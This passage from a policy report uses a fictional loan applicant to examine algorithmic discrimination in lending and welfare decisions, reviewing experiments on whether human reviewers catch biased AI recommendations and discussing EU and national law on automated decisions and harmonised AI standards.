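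The people affected cannot see the pattern either. Napolitano reports that in France, Facebook showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and those for mechanics 6% of the time. A woman who never saw the mechanic's job would not have known to complain. The campaign group Global Witness found the pattern by investigating the platform, and the Dutch and French equality bodies later ruled that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements was discriminatory.

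Command over fairness therefore depends on the bank's analyst, who has to compare both the system's and the officers' decisions across groups, which takes some skill. With 2,000 applicants, chance alone would produce a gap of 2.5 points or more about one time in twenty, so the analyst might reasonably dismiss it. The difference between correcting half of the mistakes and correcting a quarter is much clearer, because chance would produce it far less than one time in a hundred.

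However, counting reversals alone would mislead the analyst. An officer who corrected half of the mistakes in each group would reverse 17% of refusals in A and 8% in B, because B's refusals contain fewer mistakes. The bank must re-examine a sample of refusals from each group to find out which were wrong.

A correction for one group can also harm another, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check. *Human rights by design* (2023), by the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights, quotes a consultation participant who warned that lowering the risk of gender discrimination may raise the risk of discrimination based on disability or ethnicity. The analyst should therefore compare groups by several characteristics, and by combinations of them where the groups are large enough.

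### Using sensitive data to find bias

To compare groups, the bank has to know who belongs to each. It usually knows its customers' sex and age, which the GDPR treats as ordinary personal data. The GDPR limits the use of sensitive data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) noted that indirect discrimination is hard to detect without such data, but that EU law had no specific exemption for collecting them to look for bias.

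The AI Act created one in Article 10(5), but only for providers of high-risk systems. In July 2026 the European Union deleted that paragraph and moved the rule to a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers of high-risk systems and the providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Pires's bank can therefore use it as well as the software firm. The processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the organisation has to meet six conditions:

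- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job;
- it limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security measures, including pseudonymisation;
- it controls and documents access, and only authorised people have it;
- it does not pass the data to anyone else or let others access them;
- it deletes them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first;
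- it records why it needed these data and why others would not have been enough.

The bank could, for example, ask applicants to volunteer their ethnic origin, keep the answers from loan officers and compare refusal rates between ethnic groups. It could not then use the answers for marketing. *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) concludes that an employer would breach both the AI Act and the GDPR if it collected sensitive data to correct bias in recruitment and then used them for other purposes.

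Two of the conditions make supervision harder. The bank is not allowed to pass the data to the software firm, which is best placed to repair the model. And if the bank deletes the data after correcting a bias, it has to collect new data to check whether the bias has returned.

An organisation can sometimes avoid holding the data. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that, in the DUO case, the national statistics agency shared data with the foundation Algorithm Audit, whose analysis suggested that the bias was stronger than the government had thought. If a bank can get anonymous group figures in a similar way, the first condition requires it to use them.

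It is also unclear whether the bank may use Article 4a to examine its loan officers. The article does not specify whether the bias must come from the software. A recital states that bias can result from a deployer's actions, which supports including the officers' reviews. The sensible reading is that the article covers them, since an applicant experiences the combined result of the software and the officer's review.

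Some critics think the new rule permits too much. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) counts it among the changes that weaken or complicate safeguards. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* had already objected to the earlier version because nobody had explained what "necessity" means, leaving companies to interpret it for themselves. A list of customers by religion or ethnic origin could do great harm if it leaked. But keeping group membership secret also makes it harder to show that a bank discriminates.

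Article 4a has applied since 27 July 2026, but it expressly creates no obligation for deployers to look for bias. The software firm's duty to examine its data for bias is among those postponed until December 2027. A bank has a reason not to look for bias, because it may produce evidence against itself. But if applicants manage to raise a presumption of discrimination, the bank has to disprove it, which will be difficult if it has never compared the groups.

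## Whether human reviewers catch errors and bias

People who review a machine's recommendations sometimes correct its bias, but in several recent experiments they mostly passed it on. The result depends largely on whether reviewers have information the machine lacks, and the time and freedom to use it.

### Choosing candidates for a job

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to screen job applications with a simulated AI system. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were equally qualified. Two were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so anyone who rejected that candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other.

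Without advice, participants favoured the white candidates for high-status jobs 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the system recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the system had a milder bias, modelled on that of real language models, it favoured white candidates 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time. Even some participants who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices considerably.

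The four candidates were equally good, so no single choice was a mistake and participants lost nothing by agreeing with the system. The experiment shows how easily a biased system can sway a close decision, but not whether experienced recruiters would follow the system when good evidence contradicted it.

Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, found better results in the records of Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, software has first shown them a list of 100 candidates, which they can use or skip. Kaya and Bogers compared women's chances of hearing from a recruiter with men's across 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. They express the comparison as a ratio, where 1 means equal chances and 0.70 means women's chances were 70% of men's.

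| How Jobindex found the candidates | Women's chances relative to men's |
|---|---|
| The software's top recommendations, without a recruiter | 0.70 |
| Recruiters choosing from the software's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters searching without the list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters searching after they had looked at the list | 0.88 |
| List and later search together | 0.85 |

Recruiters who used the list corrected part of its bias. When they then searched for more candidates, they found a more balanced group than recruiters who had skipped the list. Kaya and Bogers think looking at the list influenced the later search, but the records do not show how.

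The recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the two sets of vacancies may differ in other ways. The ratios also include every CV online, whether or not the person suited the job, and Jobindex does not know whom the employers hired.

Conditions at Jobindex were also favourable. The portal hides names, photos and gender from its recruiters, who see about 106 CVs for each vacancy and can contact people the software never suggested. These conditions are very different from those of a loan officer who has 90 seconds to confirm a refusal.

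### Professionals in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024).

The researchers first had 528 other people play the applicants. These applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for work, and decided how much of an invested loan to pay back, which stood in for creditworthiness. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

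About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" system that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not prevent discrimination, and the professionals followed the generic system as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone had favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not remove the nationality bias.

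The professionals did not cancel out the system's bias, and their own preferences also affected their choices. When the researchers asked them beforehand which kinds of applicant they favoured, Germans tended to prefer Germans and Italians to prefer Italians. These preferences had about the same effect whether the professionals used the fair system, the generic system or no system at all.

All this happened even though the professionals did not follow the advice closely. When a system graded one applicant two points higher than the other, the professionals still chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the grades. Reviewers can evidently disagree with a system often and still pass on its discrimination, so a bank cannot prove that its review prevents bias by showing how often its officers overrule the score.

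The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants, who saw themselves as representing their employer and put the company's interests before their own view of fairness. These participants wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

Oversight had little chance to do better in the experiment, because the professionals saw only the same few facts as the generic system. None of them could have found something like Joana Pires's five good summers in an account history.

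### Debt claims and parole

When someone sued over a debt in the United States does not respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff must check that the claim meets the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, re-examined 188 cases that the Superior Court of Los Angeles had decided in favour of companies that buy debts. In 4% of them the court should not have granted the judgment at all, in 10% it should have reduced the amount, and in 32% the company should have corrected errors first. The court's lawyers have about four minutes to review each case, which typically runs to 55 pages.

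The researchers then had 66 law students review cases with or without an AI assistant. The assistant checks each legal requirement and links its answer to highlighted passages in the documents. With its help, the students were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. They made up to 62% fewer errors on some requirements that involved a lot of searching. They still accepted some wrong advice. They also had more time than the court's staff do, so the effect could be different in a busy office.

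A smaller experiment tested whether people decide more fairly if they can see that a system may be biased. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, asked 48 members of the American public to grant or deny parole. The participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the system's supposed ethnic bias. For each participant, the researchers measured the gap between the shares of Black and white candidates denied parole. The average gap was 27 percentage points without AI, 19 with the recommendation alone and 14 with both the recommendation and the chart.

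These figures look impressive, but the participants decided 8 cases alone, 16 with the recommendation and 32 with the chart. Gaps that arise by chance shrink as the number of cases grows. The last column shows the average gap for people who simply toss a coin:

| Condition | Cases | Gap in the experiment | Gap from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 27 points | 27 points |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 19 points | 20 points |
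| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 14 points | 14 points |

Daish and colleagues concluded from a simulation run beforehand that the different numbers of cases would not distort the results. The match with the coin tosses suggests that they did. The chart may still help, but showing that would require an experiment with equal numbers of cases. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout.

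### People, machines and both together

A bank needs to know whether an officer with a score decides better than an officer alone, and whether the two together do better than the score alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating automated survey of experiments, found that people with AI did better than people without it by about half a standard deviation (0.53), which researchers consider a medium-sized effect. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

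Suppose a bank officer judges 70 of 100 applications correctly, the system 80, and the officer with the system 76. Adding the system would get six more decisions right if officers had been deciding alone, but adding the officer would get four more wrong if the system had been.

The survey's predecessor, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024), covered 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by a smaller margin of 0.23. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that there was no clear loss in the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone, and that the combination did better than either when people were better than the AI to begin with.

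Based on that last finding, sending seasonal workers' applications to loan officers could improve decisions even if the system does better across all applicants. But results vary greatly between experiments, and these averages measure performance, not discrimination, so the bank cannot use them to judge whether its own review is fair.

### Accepting what the machine says

Experts are also prone to automation bias. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, however experienced they were.

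The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and when they had a favourable view of AI. A bank that lets officers confirm an AI system's refusal with one click but requires a written justification to approve the loan is therefore likely to make the bias worse.

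People may also check more carefully when the work is their own. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks they knew from their jobs. Many of the other participants were online workers who had no stake in the outcome and had reason to finish quickly. However, the radiologists show that expertise alone does not prevent automation bias.

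Training might help reviewers catch errors, but the evidence is indirect. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), researchers gave people wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks. Cadets at the United States Military Academy followed it about 8% of the time and members of the public about 18%. The cadets had not been chosen at random, so their training may not explain the difference.

Explanations have had mixed results. Daish and colleagues cite an experiment in which people accepted advice more readily when it came with an explanation, but did not decide more accurately. The assistant in the Los Angeles study probably worked better because it showed students where to find the evidence. An officer can check a highlighted bank transfer, but a chart showing that income counted for 40% of the score gives the officer much less to check.

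Another idea is to have reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI. In 560 assessments with AI, they switched to the AI's side of an important threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer in 38. Deciding first therefore did not fully protect them from the AI's errors. The 38 cases are 7% of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so the risk when the AI is wrong is higher.

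Recording a reviewer's first answer is still useful because it shows an organisation how often reviewers change their answers after seeing the machine's output, and whether the new answers are better.

### Advice that fits a prejudice

Reviewers may follow a machine's advice mainly when it matches what they already believe, which researchers call selective adherence. In an early experiment that raised this concern, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public in 2019 to predict the behaviour of criminal defendants, with or without an algorithm's risk score. The scores tended to raise participants' risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white ones.

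According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, people who saw the scores in that experiment predicted more accurately on average than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. They also wrongly rated fewer defendants of both races as dangerous, though the scores did not help everyone equally.

In 2023 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published experiments from the Netherlands about teachers' contracts. Members of the public followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, and it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. Civil servants did not show this pattern in a later experiment. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were more careful because of a recent scandal, in which the Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory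 algorithm to check childcare benefits.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their professionals, too, followed the generic system more often when its recommendations reflected their preferences. That alone does not prove selective adherence, because someone who prefers men will agree more often with a system that favors men, even if its advice has the same effect on everybody.

Attempts to reduce prejudice have not proved reliable. Wilson and colleagues had some participants take an implicit association test, which measures unconscious links between race and social status, before they screened the CVs. Choices that went against the usual stereotypes rose by about 13%, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. Hiding names and gender, as Jobindex does, removes some of the information that people could use to discriminate, but nobody there tested how much difference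 it makes.

Encouraging people to overrule the machine more often does not solve the problem either. *Man and machine* reports that people often overrode the recommendations in several later studies, and that some overrides meant longer sentences for Black people.

### Too little time, too little information

In the tumour experiment, time pressure did not make the experts abandon correct answers more often, but it made their errors larger. A bank that counts wrong decisions without measuring how wrong they are could miss this effect.

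The Jobindex records suggest that attention helps. When recruiters searched without the list, the ratio was 0.69 among the CVs they merely saw and 0.81 among the people they contacted. Kaya and Bogers attribute the improvement to closer scrutiny. That is plausible, but confirming it would require an experiment that gives randomly chosen recruiters more time.

Extra time is of little use to reviewers who have only the information the machine has. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studies the internet and society, gives two examples from lending in which a reviewer with additional relevant information can correct an unjustified refusal. An applicant's income may have dropped because they are receiving parental benefits, or they may own property that could secure the loan.

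Software like the Los Angeles assistant can help the reviewer find the missing fact if it is in the file, but otherwise someone has to ask the applicant. A loan officer could probably learn more about Pires's winters from a ten-minute phone call than from studying the score for another ten minutes.

Reviewers also need to learn from their results. The professionals in Italy and Germany complained that they would not find out whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of the project, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. A bank would normally have such data only for the loans it grants.

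### Blame for the reviewer

If an officer lends to Pires despite a bad score and Pires doesn't repay, a manager will ask why the officer ignored the system. But probably nobody will ever know if the officer refuses a customer who would have repaid. The EDPS warns that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to be right.

Even if the officer follows the system, the bank can blame her for missing the system's error. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) hold that people are morally responsible if they have enough power, knowledge and self-control. An officer who has 90 seconds for each file and cannot lend without a manager's approval lacks the knowledge and the power, so blaming her would be unfair, and the responsibility belongs to whoever organised her work.

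*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes that reviewers should be able to override a system without harming their careers. It also proposes that their training should include cases with known errors, similar to the hidden test cases the EDPS suggests. Because these are recommendations rather than trial results, they don't show that reviewers of loans or benefits would catch more real errors.

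### Green's critique

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined whether lawmakers had good reason to rely on human oversight. He reviewed 41 policy documents, including 23 laws and bills. Some of the policies restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require officials to keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be meaningful.

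Green argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably perform the checks these policies require. The policies can then make matters worse, because an agency can introduce a faulty or unjust algorithm by promising that an official will check its results. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can shift the blame to that official.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares careless talk of a "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. It advises readers to ask what effect the person has and whether there is evidence of it.

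Sterz and colleagues consider the research more mixed. They point to studies in which operators did catch a machine's errors, and to designs that make this easier. In one design, the software produces a set of possible answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set contains only one answer, the software decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This has made decisions more accurate for certain tasks.

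The newer experiments mostly support Green's doubts about reliability. The American participants copied the biased hiring system, and the professionals in Italy and Germany reproduced discrimination despite an explicit warning. The Danish recruiters were an exception, but they only reduced the software's bias. Lawmakers therefore cannot safely assume that a reviewer will catch discrimination.

Green, however, defines human oversight as a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result. The critique therefore does not cover an analyst who compares thousands of decisions or a manager who refuses to buy the system. Evidence that loan officers overlook a pattern is a good reason to employ such an analyst.

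### What accuracy scores leave out

*Better together*, an article on human oversight in the AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, alongside equal treatment. Experiments that count correct answers don't measure accountability or empathy, but Pires might value both even if the bank had a good reason to refuse her.

A human reviewer does not automatically provide this. The professionals who put their company's interests first might have been unsympathetic to Pires, and an officer who never speaks to applicants cannot show them much empathy. To find out whether review serves these values, the bank would have to ask customers whether anyone listened to them, and check whether reviewers could explain and change their decisions.

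### Proving that oversight works

Green wants government agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it for important decisions. An agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision, and show that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves officials' decisions. It would then publish this justification, and could use the algorithm only after democratic review and approval. Green would prohibit any algorithm that violates fundamental rights, even with human oversight.

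Pires's bank could test its review with old loans. Suppose it takes 100 customers who repaid and 100 who did not, all of whom its current system would refuse, and gives their files and scores to loan officers who do not know which customers repaid. If the officers approve 60 of those who repaid and 20 of those who did not, they can clearly distinguish between borrowers whom the system would refuse alike. If they approve 15 from each group, they are doing no better than chance, although the bank could truthfully say that its officers overturn 15% of refusals.

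*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a study of six systems, uses a simpler measure to judge whether oversight is merely nominal: how often reviewers reject the system's recommendations. A rate near zero is a useful warning sign, but a higher rate does not show that reviewers are rejecting the right recommendations. The bank should also compare the results for women and men.

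Green's proposal rightly puts the burden of proof on the agency, which chooses the system, sets the reviewers' workload and has the records, while a person who has lost a benefit controls none of these. But a strict version of the proposal could prolong bad decision-making. The court in Los Angeles made many mistakes without AI and would go on making them if it had to wait for perfect evidence, so a new system should be compared with the existing process.

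An agency cannot learn everything in advance. Amsterdam's welfare model looked acceptable when tested on old applications but failed in a pilot. Approval should therefore allow a small trial under normal working conditions, with a fixed end date and a remedy for anyone it harms. The agency should repeat the test when the software or the workload changes. Democratic approval suits a welfare office better than a private bank, but a bank can still test its reviewers and publish the results.

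If the test shows that the officers catch few errors, the bank may still have a good reason to keep them, because customers like Pires should be able to reach someone responsible. But the bank should not tell those customers or a court that the officers protect customers against discrimination.

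## Whether common standards would make outcomes fairer

If every bank designs its own test of its loan officers, Joana Pires can't compare the results. Officers at one bank might overturn 30% of the refusals customers complain about, while officers at another overturn 5% of a random sample of refusals. The first bank seems to make six times as many mistakes, although the two could be equally good.

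The EESC called for European norms and standards for AI in 2017. The argument that they would help people like Pires runs like this:

1. People's protection against bad automated decisions depends on where they live and which organisation decides.
2. Shared requirements would lead organisations to treat similar cases alike.
3. Auditors could compare one organisation with another.
4. The people affected would have a known benchmark to hold an organisation to.
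5. Outcomes would therefore be fairer.

Legislators can write the shared requirements into a law, which binds everyone it covers. They can also leave the details to technical standards, which experts draft and companies can choose to follow. The variation in protection is clearest in national laws.

### Four ways to fill a gap in the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR lets a national law authorise automated decisions if the law contains "suitable measures" to safeguard people's rights, but it doesn't specify the measures. In 2019 the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri compared what governments had done with this freedom and sorted them into four groups, which *The Use of Algorithms within Administrative Procedures* quotes:

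| Malgieri's label | What the national law did | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Authorised no specific automated decisions | Most, including Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden and Finland |
| Neutral | Authorised some, without specific safeguards | Germany, and partly Austria and Belgium |
| Procedural | Required steps such as notification, review or an impact assessment | The United Kingdom, Ireland and partly Slovenia |
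| Proactive | Added new rights, such as learning how much each factor counted | France and Hungary |

Green later counted eight EU member states whose data protection laws specifically address solely automated decisions.

The labels can be misleading. A country that has not authorised any automated decisions has one fewer exception to the general prohibition, so on paper its residents may be better protected than Germans were. Other national laws can change this. Sweden, for example, is in Malgieri's negative group, but a Swedish law in force since July 2018 allows public authorities to decide cases automatically.

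Courts and data protection authorities also interpreted the common wording in different ways. The Future of Privacy Forum (2022) reviewed their decisions and found both trends and outliers. It noted that cases became more frequent only after the GDPR began to apply in 2018.

### A benefit claim in Paris and Madrid

When a French authority bases a decision about someone on an algorithm, for example to refuse housing benefit, it must tell them so. If the person asks, it must also explain in plain language how far the algorithm influenced the decision, which data it used, where the data came from and how much each criterion counted. Authorities with more than 50 staff must publish the rules behind their main algorithms online.

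France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2018 that an authority must understand its algorithm well enough to explain in detail how it processed someone's data. An algorithm that can revise its own rules therefore cannot be the only basis for a decision unless a human controls and validates it.

Spain, by contrast, loosened its rules. A 1992 law required the competent body to approve an authority's software in advance and publish its characteristics, but legislators dropped both duties in 2007. Since then, an authority has mainly had to name the body responsible for the system and the body that hears challenges. *The Use of Algorithms within Administrative Procedures* calls this deregulation and criticises the balance as too favourable to automation.

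The claimant in Madrid still has some protection. Since the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on credit scores, anyone subject to a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR can demand an explanation, in Spain as in France. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court also ordered the government to give the foundation Civio access to the source code of BOSCO, a programme that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. But if an official in Madrid signs the refusal after properly reviewing the file, the GDPR's right to an explanation does not apply, whereas the French duty still would.

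### Finland and Germany change their rules

Finland no longer belongs to Malgieri's negative group. A law in force since 1 May 2023 lets authorities automate decisions "despite the prohibition" in the GDPR, as Finnish Customs puts it. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, automates a decision only if nothing in the case needs individual assessment, and otherwise an official decides. The agency doesn't use learning AI for these decisions.

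According to the Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making*, applicants are told that a computer has decided their case and can ask for a review of a negative decision. For each type of case, the authority also issues a separate decision explaining why it may use automation. This is close to the individual judgment that defenders of human dignity rely on, because the law leaves questions that need judgment to people and the rest to software. A scoring system like the one at Pires's bank would be hard to fit into the Finnish model because it learned its rules from old records. However, her bank is private, and the Finnish law covers only public authorities.

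Finnish Customs also uses automation to process some requests for review, so an importer who challenges an automated decision may receive an automated answer.

Germany has replaced the provision on scoring that a court in Wiesbaden doubted in the SCHUFA case. The new section 37a of the data protection act adds an exception for scoring to the GDPR's exceptions for contracts and consent. The Bundestag, the federal parliament, adopted the section on 17 April 2026, and the text largely follows a draft from 2024, according to a paper from the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's parliament. The section has applied since November. The consumer federation vzbv calls it the first comprehensive legal basis for scoring in Germany. vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) explains that people can demand a human review, state their view and contest the decision if a company relies decisively on their score.

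The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) welcomed the draft's aim of legal certainty but thought it would not achieve this. It objected in particular to an outright ban on using address data in scores. Under the ban, a software firm that sells one scoring model across Europe would have to remove the postcode for German customers but could keep it elsewhere if equal treatment law allowed. Two applicants with identical finances could then get different answers because one lives in Aachen and the other a few kilometres away in Belgium.

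### Common principles and a treaty

Several organisations have tried to describe what these laws should have in common. The European Law Institute's *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision in the EU* (2022) mainly address the "operator", which in Pires's case is the bank. The operator must ensure that its system is designed and operated lawfully. It must disclose the automation, and may not use the system's complexity as an excuse for failing to give reasons for a decision. People should have the alternative of exercising their rights through a human being. The operator should also offer human review of decisions with particularly serious or irreversible effects.

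These principles are voluntary, and some are too general to settle a dispute. For example, they call for "reasonable and proportionate" human oversight, and a bank that gives its officers 90 seconds per file could claim to meet that standard.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a treaty, so it can bind governments. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force, which it had not done by the end of 2025. A government that ratifies it must ensure that people have accessible and effective remedies if the use of AI violates their human rights. The authorities must be able to see how an organisation uses a system that could significantly affect those rights. People must have enough information to contest decisions that an AI system made or "substantially informed", and be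 able to complain to a competent authority.

The words "substantially informed" would help Pires if a loan officer had approved the refusal of her loan after seeing the score, because the treaty does not require the decision to be solely automated. However, governments must provide remedies only to the extent that their existing international obligations require. They must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on behalf of those authorities, but can choose other measures for the rest of the private sector. Depending on that choice, the treaty may give Pires no new right against her bank.

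Conticelli (2026), in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, compares how different legal systems would handle two invented cases, a fully automated welfare decision and a partly automated licensing decision. Legal systems increasingly accept AI in such procedures, but it can still erode people's rights to be heard, to get adequate reasons and to have meaningful human oversight. Legal systems that grant similar rights may therefore still protect people poorly in practice.

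### A floor or a ceiling

A common law can also reduce protection. If the EU replaced all national rules on public algorithms with the Spanish ones, authorities would treat claimants in Paris and Madrid the same way, but those in Paris would be worse off than before.

The effect of common standards on fairness depends on whether countries may go further than them. The Platform Work Directive sets a minimum, so a government can give couriers stronger rights. The AI Act generally prevents governments from adding their own restrictions on the AI systems it covers, though they may adopt rules that are better for workers. Software firms prefer a single rule because they can sell the same product everywhere. For the people affected, a minimum is safer than a single rule unless legislators set the single rule very high.

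Requiring everyone to follow the same rule doesn't make the rule fair. From 1986 to 2010, American federal law imposed the same minimum prison sentence for 5 grams of crack cocaine as for 500 grams of powder cocaine. Judges everywhere had to apply this ratio, and it harmed Black defendants much more because prosecutors charged them with crack offences far more often. Consistent sentencing couldn't correct this, because the unfairness came from which offences the law treated as equal.

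### How a harmonised standard works

The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. Technical standards are meant to supply the details, as in EU law on toys or lifts. The Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for a standard, and their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts it. The Commission then checks the draft and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal.

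From then on, a provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity. Suppose the firm that sold Pires's bank its scoring system follows a cited standard on human oversight. The authorities must assume that the system meets the Act's oversight requirements, as far as the standard covers them, unless someone shows otherwise. The standard is voluntary, so the firm can do things differently, but then it has to demonstrate compliance by itself. Most firms will probably prefer to follow the standard.

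The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers. It doesn't establish that the bank obeyed the GDPR or treated women and men equally. It also doesn't cover most of what goes wrong at the bank. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that its request for standards covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act. Those articles deal with the system and its provider. The duty to appoint competent and properly supported overseers is in Article 26, which applies to the bank as deployer.

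One criterion on the Commission's checklist for assessing draft standards is that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, rather than a company's competence or resources. That makes sense for a lift, which a laboratory can test. It fits human oversight badly, because a standard for the software could require a clear screen but could not require that staff have enough time to read it.

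The benchmark is therefore less useful to Pires than supporters of common standards assume. In a dispute, the presumption would help the software firm. She could use the standard against the firm only by showing that it had not met one of the standard's requirements. To do that she would need to read the standard, and standards organisations normally sell their standards. In March 2024, however, the Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission must therefore give people access to those it has cited.

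### One finished standard

The Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. An updated request in June 2025 extended the deadline to August, which they also missed, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The delay was one reason legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

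On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had cited the first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The standard covers quality management, which Article 17 of the Act requires of providers. A provider needs written procedures for designing and testing its systems, managing data and risks, reporting incidents and keeping records, and must set out who is accountable for what.

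Good procedures could have helped Pires. If the software firm had had to record where its data came from, someone might have noticed that most of the records came from salaried customers. But the firm could also have documented this fully and sold the system anyway. A quality management standard makes a firm organise its work, but it cannot by itself ensure that the firm's scores are right for seasonal workers.

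The Commission considered using an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, instead, but rejected it because its management system had a different purpose and a different concept of risk. Risk in the international standard mainly concerns an organisation's own objectives, while risk in the Act concerns harm to people's health, safety and rights. If the bank wrongly refuses Pires, the risk to its own objectives is the loss of a little interest income. Under the Act, the loss of her workshop counts as well.

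### What the missing standards should contain

In October 2026, the standards on human oversight and bias were still in development. The draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and prEN 18283 covers managing bias. All ongoing projects are confidential, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). Anyone can comment on a draft during its public enquiry, but at other times outsiders have to rely mostly on what the European Commission requested.

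On human oversight, the request repeats Article 14's division between what providers build into a system and what they leave to the organisation using it. A good standard could add detail, for example by requiring the software firm to test whether loan officers correctly understand the on-screen reasons for an estimate like Pires's 9%. A bank would find the results useful when comparing products.

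The Commission wanted procedures for detecting and correcting bias in data, including discrimination through proxies. A firm following such a standard would presumably have to check whether gaps in income act as a proxy for parental leave. It is hard to decide how specific the procedure should be. A firm can overlook festival workers if the standard only requires it to "identify relevant groups", but a standard that lists the groups will omit somebody.

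In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems of this kind. They criticised the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) describes measures that CEN and CENELEC agreed in October 2025 to speed up the work. Small groups would finish the late drafts, and a standard could be published without the usual final vote. This may well save months, but it also means that fewer people shape the text and that the national standards bodies lose a last chance to reject it.

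### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, counted 143 members of JTC 21. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, or 55% together (Euronews, 2025). Only 9% of members represented civil society. Almost a quarter of the corporate representatives came from American companies, including four each from Microsoft and IBM.

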